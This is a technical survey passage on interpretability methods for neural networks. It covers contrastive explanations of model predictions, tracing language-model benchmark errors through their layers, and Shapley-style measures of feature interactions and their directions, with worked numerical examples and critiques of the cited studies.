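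Even the plausible alternatives to a language model's output may be too many to examine one by one. Yin and Neubig took common target words, computed contrastive explanations of GPT-2's predictions for each target against 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils that had similar explanations. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When it was "man", one group contained words for things that are not people, such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". It might then be enough to examine one foil from each group.

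In each of these cases, the foil is another output for the same input. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes this from a question about two situations, such as why the model called one photograph a beagle and another a foxhound. The paper calls the outcome in the second situation a surrogate. Answering such a question requires comparing the two inputs.

### Contrasting concepts in images

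Contrastive explanations appeared earlier in image classification. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) includes an example with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Ordinary relevance propagation produced the same heat map for both classes, covering both animals. A contrastive version with "zebra" as the target highlighted only the zebra.

A heat map can't separate two breeds of dog in this way if the evidence for both is in the same place. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) therefore attributes the logit difference to visual concepts instead of pixels. It breaks down the hidden representations of images from the target class into ten recurring patterns, the concepts, so that each representation is approximately a sum of these patterns with different strengths. It then uses integrated gradients, with a baseline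 of zero for every strength, to divide the logit difference among the concepts.

They also split each score into the concept's effects on the two logits, which resolves the ambiguity of a positive score. Suppose a concept resembling floppy ears raises the logit by 3 for "beagle", 2.5 for "English foxhound" and 0.5 for "Rhodesian ridgeback". Its score is 0.5 against the foxhound and 2.5 against the ridgeback, though its effect on "beagle" is the same in both comparisons.

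Visser and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One concept that was important for beagles in general did little to distinguish them from foxhounds. Another concept, although it came from the beagle images, favoured the foxhound. More concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the foil was the ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often.

Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts moved the logit difference further in the expected direction than removing two random ones. The advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil, but an ordinary ranking cannot single these out, so it was a weak baseline for this comparison. Reducing images to ten concepts also loses information, and Visser and colleagues trust the order and signs of the scores more than their size.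 Since all ten concepts come from images of the target class, the explanation may miss a feature that only the foil has.

### When the foil makes little difference

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary explanations for nine text classifiers, using relevance propagation and two gradient methods, and found that the two can be nearly the same. On film reviews, where the only classes are positive and negative, the words that the two kinds of explanation selected had an agreement score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is expected, because if the two logits always add up to zero, their difference is twice the target's logit, and the contrastive scores are double the ordinary ones.

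With more classes, the similarity depended on the model. The table shows rank correlations between the two kinds of explanation for three sizes of each model.

| Model | Five medical professions | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

T5 was the only model that generated the class label as text, choosing from its whole vocabulary. Much of the evidence for any label may then be evidence for producing a label at all, and a contrast removes that evidence. The explanations also differed more when the model's two most likely classes were close in probability. Contrasts are therefore most useful for generated text and close decisions, and they add little when a model chooses between a few well-separated classes. Eberle and colleagues note that datasets with hundreds of similar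 labels might have given different results.

They also tested the claim that people explain things contrastively. For 100 biographies, annotators marked the words that explained either why the person was, for instance, a surgeon, or why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. They marked an average of eight words for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question. But annotators who answered different questions agreed with one another about as much as those who answered the same question. The models' contrastive explanations also matched the human choices no better than their non-contrastive ones.

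Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. This is weaker evidence against Miller than it may seem, because he holds that people often leave the foil unstated, and annotators who were asked the plain question may have had one in mind. The shorter answers are not clear evidence for Miller either, because the two groups had different guidelines and only the contrastive group went through a selection round.

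### Tracing a language model's errors

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried the approach on errors that language models make on ordinary benchmarks. The target is the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, and the foil is a token that would have continued the answer correctly. Relevance propagation then divides the difference between their logits among the tokens of the prompt and of the answer so far. Tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the error, and those with negative scores pushed it towards the correct continuation.

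Four large language models each proposed the first wrong token as the target, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. Tan and colleagues chose the foil from the failing model's ten most likely tokens, taking the highest-ranked one that would lead to a correct answer when substituted. If there was none, they consulted a stronger model of the same family and, as a last resort, used their own judgement. They also required the target's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, so that the model had clearly preferred the error.

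| Benchmark | Task | Failing model | Failures | With a usable pair | Average input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 tokens |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 tokens |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 tokens |
| EvalPlus | Programming | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 tokens |

On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of the failures were excluded because no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. On EvalPlus, the most common reason for exclusion was difficulty finding the first wrong token. The results therefore describe only the minority of errors that depend on one identifiable token choice. The number of cases behind some of the results is also unclear, because the percentages imply about 145 usable failures on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus together, but an appendix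 that is supposed to cover all of them counts 57.

In most of the usable cases on every benchmark except MATH, Tan and colleagues thought they could tell what had gone wrong from the scores of the input tokens alone. The most common pattern was that a relevant token had too little influence. For example, one prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative score for this model, but a clearly negative one for the larger Qwen3-4B.

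In the other pattern, an irrelevant token had too much influence. In one programming task, the function had to list the even digits between a and b, whichever was larger. Qwen3-0.6B started the range at "a" instead of at the smaller of the two, and the "(a" in the function's first line had a high score. This pattern was frequent on EvalPlus and GAIA2, often together with the first pattern.

The itinerary alone shows that the model broke the rule about commas. The scores also show that the rule had hardly any influence on this choice, rather than a strong influence that something else outweighed. But people decided which tokens should have mattered, which was difficult. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. After the discussion, they agreed in 83 per cent of 24 programming cases.

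Masking gives a less subjective test. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the error. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with their version of relevance propagation and 3.7 with plain gradients, which failed in 3.3 per cent of cases. The scores therefore identify tokens that the error depends on. However, masking counted as successful even if the model did not switch to the correct token, and Tan and colleagues did not compare the results with masking randomly chosen tokens.

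The choice of foil mattered little here. When three other plausible pairs of tokens were tried for 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

### Following the contrast through the layers

Where the input scores didn't explain the prediction, Tan and colleagues built a graph to trace it through the network's layers. Each node is the relevance of one token's hidden representation at one layer, and each connection shows how much relevance passes between two nodes. They removed weak nodes and connections and kept only those that lead to the final prediction. Computing the connections normally takes a separate backward pass for every token at every layer. By combining 16 passes into one, they cut the time for a 63-token input from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds. The speedup was smaller for long inputs.

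In one case, a prompt told the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly, but continued with "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of an opening bracket. The bracket tokens in the prompt had strongly negative scores, as they should, but the logit for "First" was still 5.25 higher than the logit for the bracket. In the graph, support for the bracket rose sharply at layer 16 and exceeded support for "First". Several large contributions from layers 18, 20 and 23 then decided the output in favour of "First". The graph shows where this reversal happened, but not why those layers promoted copying the prompt.

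Across the 23 cases that needed a graph, the largest shifts mostly occurred between layers 20 and 26 of the model's 28. Tan and colleagues suggest that attempts to correct such errors should focus on the last six to eight layers. They also looked for distinct types of failure in the graphs, but different ways of grouping the cases gave inconsistent results.

### Comparing model sizes and training checkpoints

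Tan and colleagues tested the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B had failed. The larger models preferred the correct token in most cases. Tokens stating the instruction, such as "not allowed to use any commas", clearly pushed the larger models toward the correct token, but did not do so in the smallest model. In the cases that the larger models still got wrong, the scores hardly changed with model size.

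A similar comparison across the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think started with the model's errors after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The model's preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily. The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly because the task description and the answer so far stopped favouring the error. The instruction's influence grew more gradually. Later training on preferences between answers strengthened all three effects, while the final stage of reinforcement learning added little.

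Tan and colleagues take these shifts as evidence that the larger and better-trained models improve for the right reasons. This is partly circular, because the scores from their version of relevance propagation add up approximately to the logit difference. When a model comes to prefer the correct token, some scores therefore have to become more negative. Only how the scores are distributed across the prompt is additional evidence. The cases were also chosen because the weakest model had failed on them, which would make almost any other model look better.

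### Errors that remain unexplained

On MATH, many errors remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41. After writing "1.4", it predicted "0" rather than "1" as the next digit. The error lies in the calculation itself, so no word in the prompt favours one digit over the other. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining it would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, whereas their graphs add up all the numbers in a token's hidden representation.

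In another mathematics problem, most of the relevance came from the beginning-of-text token and the model's internal biases, and very little came from its written reasoning. The contrast shows that the written steps had little to do with the wrong answer, but it does not explain what produced the bias.

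## Measuring how much features matter together

An attribution divides the joint effect of several features among them, and a contrastive score does the same with the difference between two logits. One can also give the joint effect a score of its own. For two features, this interaction is

I = f(both) − f(first alone) − f(second alone) + f(neither).

The last term adds back the baseline output, because each single-feature output includes it and subtracting both removes it twice instead of once. For the function x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, the interaction is 20 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 18.

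If both features raise the output, a positive interaction means they reinforce each other and a negative one means they are redundant. Camburu's imaginary film-review model returns 0.7 for "nice" alone, 0.6 for "good" alone and 0.7 for both, so the interaction is 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6. The signs are reversed for features that lower the output.

Features can also cancel each other. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) use a network in *Explaining Explanations* that, like the earlier classifier with two switches, has a high output only when exactly one feature is on. Integrated gradients returns the same scores whether both features are off or both are on. If "high" is 1 and "low" is 0, the interaction is 0 when both are off and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 when both are on.

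### From pairs to every set of features

The Möbius transform extends this calculation to sets of any size. With v(T) for the output when only the features in T are present, the separate effect of a set S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. The output for any set of features is then the sum of the effects of all its subsets. In the example, the transform gives 2 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 18 for the pair. The Shapley value divides each of these effects equally among the features involved, as Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, explain.

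Twenty features have over a million subsets, too many for anyone to read a score for each. Researchers therefore usually report scores only for sets up to a chosen size, called the order, and have to decide what to do with the effects of larger sets. If a model outputs 12 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, its only Möbius effect is 12 for the triple. At order 2, three common indices give this model different scores.

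| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Faithful Shapley interaction index | −2 | 6 | 12 |

The Shapley interaction index is the oldest of these measures. It keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that its scores are not guaranteed to add up to the output minus the baseline output, a property called efficiency.

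The Shapley-Taylor index guarantees efficiency and leaves the scores below the top order equal to the Möbius effects. It adds the effects of larger sets to the top-order scores, and *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares the top order to the remainder of a Taylor series. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proves that no other index satisfies its five axioms, one of which requires larger effects to be handled this way. A reader of the table can trust that no feature has an effect on its own, but can't tell whether a pair's score of 4 comes from the pair itself or from a larger set.

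The Faithful Shapley interaction index is designed to predict v(T) as closely as possible, on a weighted average over all T, by adding up the scores of all the sets contained in T. According to *SHAP-IQ* (2023), it is the only index defined by such a best fit that also satisfies efficiency and three other standard axioms. In the example, it predicts −2 for each single feature and −2 − 2 + 6 = 2 for each pair, where the true outputs are all 0. The squared errors add up to 24, compared with 48 for the Shapley-Taylor scores, which predict 4 for each pair. To achieve this better fit, the index gives negative scores to features that never lower the output. Enouen and Liu prove that Faithful scores of order k are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of those models has interactions among more than k features.

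### Applying integrated gradients twice

Integrated Hessians avoid subsets altogether. A feature's integrated gradients score is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients to that score to find how much each feature contributes to it. For two different features,

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

The second derivative is the rate at which the gradient for one feature changes as the other feature changes. In the example it is 2x₂, or 6αβ along the path, so Γ₁₂ = 2 · 3 · 6 · (1/3) · (1/3) = 4. All the terms always add up to the output minus the baseline output, and each feature's terms add up to its integrated gradients score. Those scores are 8 for x₁ and 12 for x₂, which leaves 4 for x₁ by itself and 8 for x₂ by itself.

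| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x₁ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Score of x₂ | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal terms as main effects, with all interactions subtracted. But the diagonal term for x₂ is 8 here, even though x₂ has no effect on its own. Integrated gradients divide the 18 joint units between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2, giving 6 and 12, and the second application divides each share in the same ratio. The 6 becomes 2 and 4, and the 12 becomes 4 and 8. The two cross terms therefore contain only 8 of the 18 units, and the diagonal terms contain the other 10. For a plain product of two features with a baseline of zero, half the joint effect ends up in the diagonal terms. The two cross terms are also always equal for smooth functions, so they cannot show an effect that differs by direction.

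The second derivatives of a network with ReLU units are zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network. The explanation therefore describes a network slightly different from the original.

Janizek and colleagues used their method to compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer rated it positive with 98.2 per cent confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The method is fast for large numbers of features. For a small network with 500 features, they estimated that even a rough sampling of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs.

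### Exact scores for up to about 25 features

Like exact Shapley values, an exact index based on masking requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of features. Calculating the index from these outputs can take longer than running the model. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, January 2026) speeds up this calculation with a tensor method. It starts from a formula that expresses each Faithful score as the set's Möbius effect plus a correction for larger sets. The weights in this correction depend only on how many features each set contains, so an algorithm can go through the features one by one and keep track of two counts instead of comparing every set with every other.

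With 14 features and scores up to order 3, this method took 25 milliseconds, compared with about 2 seconds for existing software and 7 seconds for a direct calculation. With 20 features, it took 7.95 seconds, while the existing software ran out of memory and the direct calculation ran for more than an hour. Its results matched those of the direct calculation to within rounding error whenever both finished.

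These times exclude calls to the model, so they don't depend on which model is used. Kim and Lee averaged each subset's output over 100 background examples, which takes about 105 million model evaluations for 20 features. They put the method's limit at about 25 features, which is enough for many tabular datasets but not for a paragraph of text.

### Searching long texts for a few large interactions

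A text of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion sets of five words, too many to test each one for interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search possible by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions are large and that each of those involves few features.

SPEX uses the Fourier transform rather than the Möbius transform:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S),

where the sum runs over all sets S. The two contain the same information, and one can convert either into the other. In the example, F is 5.5 for the empty set, −5.5 for x₁, −4.5 for x₂ and 4.5 for the pair, and multiplying the last number by 4 recovers the interaction of 18. The Fourier transform is less sensitive to noise because it averages outputs. A Möbius effect of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of about 0.01 in each would grow to about 0.32.

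To find the large Fourier coefficients, SPEX builds 256 masks from eight random patterns and uses the model's outputs to compute 256 sums, each of which combines many coefficients. If sparsity holds, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify the set of features it belongs to, SPEX reverses the masking of certain features in every mask and repeats the calculation. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the reversed features. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, determines which features to reverse so that the pattern of signs identifies the set. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums, which may reveal more large coefficients. For a text of about 1,000 words, SPEX uses three sets of random patterns and 56 versions of the masks for each set, which takes 43,008 model calls.

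Kang and colleagues used R² to measure how well the coefficients predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores only single features. A small sentiment classifier classified the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions in DROP and HotpotQA.

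| Input | Model calls | Coefficients found | R² of SPEX | R² of single-feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
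| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX does better in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Methods that fit scores for all pairs could work as well as SPEX where they were still feasible. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, one such method reached 0.59 and SPEX reached 0.57.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine errors on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever would only cause strain. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. The interaction that counted most against the right answer was between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which is about not having stretched.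 Consistent with those scores, deleting the sentence raised accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent, even though the sentence should make the right answer easier to find.

### Fitting decision trees to the model's outputs

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming hierarchy, meaning that when a large set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets do too. Their method masks the input at random, records the model's outputs and fits gradient boosted trees to them, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Decision trees suit a hierarchy because they add features one at a time. An algorithm then computes the trees' exact Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these are enough to preserve the fit.

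ProxySPEX matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls on film reviews and on an image-caption matching task. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the matching task, partly because fitting the trees also takes time. The largest budget tested was 8n·log₂n calls for an input with n features, or 16,384 calls for a review of 256 words. With this budget, ProxySPEX was also better than single-feature scores at finding which features to remove to change the output most.

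The trees may not match the model, and ProxySPEX then reports interactions that exist only in the trees. ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, tries to correct this. It uses the fact that an interaction score for the model equals the score for the trees plus the score for the difference between the model and the trees. It computes the trees' score exactly and estimates the other from the model calls already made. If the trees give 17 for a pair and the estimated correction is 1, the result is 18. The paper also gives a much faster way to compute interactions from deep trees.

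The correction helps only sometimes, because the bound on its random error scales as n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of features, k is the order of the interactions and m is the number of model calls. Thies and colleagues recommend it for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when m is far larger than n^(k−1). Without the correction, ProxySHAP handles more than 1,000 features, but its results may not approach the true values as m grows.

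Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Thies and colleagues could check the scores by trying every subset only when there were 25 features or fewer. For many larger inputs, they knew the true values because the model being explained was made of trees, which may favour a method that fits trees. But ProxySHAP also did better on other kinds of models. One test used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, on 200 image-caption pairs, each with about 60 to 72 patches and words. With 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, ProxySHAP did best at ranking features for removal. The correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result.

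### Evidence for sparsity

Kang and colleagues report that only a tiny fraction of the possible coefficients in their explanations are nonzero, about 10⁻⁷⁶ for texts of 256 to 511 words. Any list that fits on a computer would be a tiny fraction of so many possible coefficients, so this isn't evidence that the model is sparse. The drop from 370 nonzero coefficients in the shortest reviews to 82 in the longest isn't evidence of sparsity either, because R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71 over the same range and SPEX may have missed more of the interactions in long texts.

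R² is better evidence. On the longest reviews, 82 coefficients account for 71 per cent of the variation in the output, which is a lot for so few. But single-feature scores account for 59 per cent, so most of what the coefficients capture doesn't require interactions. On DROP, between a third and a half of the variation remains unexplained. It could come from a few large interactions that SPEX missed or from many small ones, and R² doesn't show which.

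The case for hierarchy has a similar weakness. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples until R² exceeded 0.9, then checked how often a set with a large coefficient still had a large coefficient after one feature was removed. It did more than 80 per cent of the time. But SPEX relies on sparsity, and the Fourier transform can create a hierarchy where the model has none. For the model that outputs 12 only when all three features are present, the Möbius transform gives one effect, while the Fourier transform gives all eight sets coefficients of the same size, 1.5. The test would find a perfect hierarchy, although no single feature or pair has any effect on its own. Hierarchy in this sense may be common enough to make ProxySPEX efficient without showing that a model builds large interactions from smaller effects. Butler and colleagues also found that the trees did poorly on an artificial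 function with ten five-feature interactions and no smaller ones.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, cite an earlier proof that the number of interactions is bounded, and put the usual number at 50 to 150 per input. They treat only a sample of the words in each prompt as features, so these counts do not show that a full prompt has equally few interactions. They also allow two kinds of interaction, one that takes effect when all its words are present and one that takes effect when any of them is. Allowing both makes a short description easier to find. A short list may still contain a lot of noise. Many of the interactions that fine-tuning removed or added involved large sets of words, largely cancelled one another and did not appear in a second language model.

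Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether only small sets of features matter without relying on any of these search methods, by training a model restricted to single features, or to single features and pairs, and comparing its accuracy with the network's. On tabular data, such restricted models often match the best results. In a bird classification task, they were far less accurate than a deep network, so assuming that only small sets matter is much less safe there.

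### How masking changes an interaction

Sarpong and Commey say that the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values. The same is true when measuring interactions. In the example, a baseline of zero gives an interaction of 18. With a baseline of 1 for both features, the four outputs are 20, 4, 10 and 2, so the interaction is 20 − 4 − 10 + 2 = 8. With a baseline of x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the interaction is 0.

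Filling in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones can create an interaction in a model that only adds. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, both features average 0, and they are always equal in the data. For the input (1, 1), replacing absent features with a baseline of zero gives 2 with both features present, 1 with either alone, and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the absent feature is inferred from the present one, either feature alone gives 2, and the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. This interaction comes from the redundancy in the data, since the model treats the features separately. Enouen and Liu prefer this kind of masking because a baseline overemphasizes the model's formula at the expense of the data, but someone who wants to know what the network computes may prefer a baseline for the same reason.

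The fast methods for text mask words in different ways. Kang and colleagues replace masked words with a token for unknown words, while Zhang and colleagues replace the words' vectors with a vector meant to carry no information, so their counts of interactions are not directly comparable. SPEX and ProxySPEX also mask about half the features at a time. For a review of 1,000 words, nearly all the masked versions keep between 450 and 550 words, scattered at random. A high R² therefore shows that the coefficients predict the model's output on such fragments. The model may behave differently when only one or two words are missing.

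## How one feature's presence changes another's importance

An interaction score measures what two features do together, but it doesn't show which of them changes the effect of the other. Suppose a classifier's score for "negative" is 1 whenever a film review contains "worst", with or without "surprisingly". The score is −0.4 with "surprisingly" alone, because the word appears more often in praise, and 0 with neither word. "Worst" completely cancels the effect of "surprisingly", but its own effect isn't canceled at all. The interaction score is 1 − 1 − (−0.4) + 0 = 0.4, whichever word comes first in the calculation.

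Every score of this kind is symmetric, because

[f(both) − f(second)] − [f(first) − f(neither)] = [f(both) − f(first)] − [f(second) − f(neither)].

The left side is the change in the first feature's effect when the second is added, and the right side is the change in the second's effect when the first is added. Both changes are 0.4 in the example, where "surprisingly" raises the effect of "worst" from 1 to 1.4 and "worst" raises the effect of "surprisingly" from −0.4 to 0. The two words have different effects, but the subtraction removes that difference.

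Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that the same score can even describe opposite logic. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is on. For an input with both on and a baseline with both off, the interaction is −1 because either feature makes the other unnecessary. The interaction is also −1 for a model that outputs 1 only if both features are on, when the input has only x₁ on and the baseline has only x₂ on. In this case, x₁ has no effect because x₂ is off in the input.

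Oh separates such cases by measuring a feature's effect alone, its effect when all the other features are present, and the effect of those other features without it. These measurements determine which of six labels the feature gets: inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (switched off by an unmet condition) or reversed. In tests on synthetic functions, interaction values alone never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, while the labels were right in about three quarters of such cases. On real tabular data, 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley values received different labels. But the labels don't show which other feature is responsible, and Oh got similar accuracy by combining existing Shapley interaction scores with ordinary attributions.

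### Bivariate Shapley values

Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, do identify the other feature. To find how important every feature is when feature i is present, they set the output to zero for all sets without i,

vᵢ(S) = v(S) if S contains i, and 0 otherwise,

and recompute all the Shapley values. For another feature j, the result is

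E(j | i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over the sets S that contain i but not j. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with some of its terms left out. One still adds the features in every possible order, but counts j's contribution only in the orders where i has already arrived.

With two words, each comes after the other in half of the possible orders. "Surprisingly" changes nothing once "worst" is present, so its score given "worst" is 0. "Worst" adds 1.4 once "surprisingly" is present, so its score given "surprisingly" is half of that, 0.7.

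These invented numbers follow a pattern that Masoomi and colleagues found in a network that classified "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. Ordinary Shapley values picked out "worst", "awful" and "surprisingly", with "surprisingly" counting strongly towards a positive label. In the bivariate scores, "surprisingly" had no influence when "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence alongside "surprisingly". "Worst" and "awful" each removed the other's influence, so the network treated them as interchangeable.

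Masoomi and colleagues call a feature directionally redundant with respect to another if its score given that other feature is zero, and call two features mutually redundant if both scores are zero. A score can be zero even when the feature affects the output, because positive and negative contributions in different contexts may cancel. They prove that mutual redundancy is transitive, so if "bad" is mutually redundant with "awful", and "awful" with "terrible", then "bad" is mutually redundant with "terrible". The proof assumes that adding a feature never lowers the output, but in their own example, adding the word "surprisingly" lowers it.

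To test the method on seven datasets, they masked the redundant features and counted how many predictions stayed the same. On handwritten digits, masking the redundant 78 per cent of the image changed no predictions, while masking the other 22 per cent left only 13 per cent of predictions unchanged. The digit result is less impressive than it sounds because masking turned regions black, and most of a digit image is already black. On film reviews, the redundant words made up only 3.5 per cent of the text, and removing so few words would seldom change a prediction anyway.

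A more demanding test masked random features in each mutually redundant group until only one was left, and accuracy hardly fell. Features in groups derived from symmetric interaction scores were less interchangeable, which is better evidence that the directional scores detect something the symmetric ones miss.

### The Metagame

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli proposed a more general construction in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (May 2026). It explains a feature's attribution rather than the model's output, and it works with any attribution method that can run on masked inputs. For feature i, the steps are as follows.

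1. Mask everything except i and compute i's attribution. This is the part of the score that i earns by itself.
2. Restore the other features one at a time, recomputing i's attribution after each.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average the change that occurs when feature j arrives. This average is the effect of j on i's importance, which Baniecki and colleagues call a meta-attribution.

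With φᵢ(S) for i's attribution when only the features in S are present, the effect of j is

φ(j→i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ φᵢ(S ∪ {i, j}) − φᵢ(S ∪ {i}) ],

where S runs over all sets without i and j. It is the Shapley value of j in a game played by the other n − 1 features, with i's attribution as the payoff.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that feature i's own part, meaning its attribution when it is alone, and the effects of all the other features add up exactly to i's original attribution. These effects are Shapley values, so they sum to the payoff with all players present minus the payoff with none. Here that difference is i's original attribution minus its own part, so adding the own part back gives the original attribution.

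The table shows the results for the function x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero.

| Attribution method | Score of x₁ | Own part | Due to x₂ | Score of x₂ | Own part | Due to x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 11 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Gradient × input | 20 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

Under integrated gradients, x₁'s score would fall to a quarter of its value without x₂, and x₂'s score would fall to zero without x₁. The Metagame correctly computes the part of each score due to the feature alone because it holds that feature, i, at its full value throughout. Integrated Hessians vary both features together, so their diagonal terms include part of the joint effect.

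The last row shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the parts the Metagame produces are only as faithful as the attribution they come from. Gradient × input gives scores that add up to 56 for an output of 20, and the Metagame divides those scores just as neatly.

Bivariate Shapley values divide the output, 20, rather than the attribution of either feature. If x₁ is kept, x₁ scores 11 and x₂ scores 9. If x₂ is kept, both score 10. Baniecki and colleagues object that a feature's score given another feature includes part of its individual effect. The 10 for x₁ given x₂ consists of 9 from the product and 1 from the separate term x₁, and that 1 would remain if the product were deleted from the function. So a bivariate score above zero isn't evidence of an interaction. It measures how much importance a feature still has after another has been added, averaged over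 all orders of adding features.

For redundancy, that can be the more useful quantity. In the film review example, the Shapley value of "surprisingly" is −0.2, which the Metagame splits into −0.4 of its own and 0.2 due to "worst". A reader would conclude that "worst" halves the importance of "surprisingly", although it removes the word's effect entirely. The bivariate score of zero shows this directly. (Anyone comparing the two papers' diagrams should know that their arrows run in opposite directions. With x₁ kept, the score for x₂ is an arrow from x₁ to x₂ for Masoomi and colleagues, and from x₂ to x₁ for Baniecki and colleagues.)

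### Where the direction comes from

When the Metagame uses Shapley values, the two directions are always equal, as with the two 9s above. Baniecki and colleagues prove that each is half the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. The two directions can differ only with an attribution method that divides joint effects unequally, such as integrated gradients or relevance propagation.

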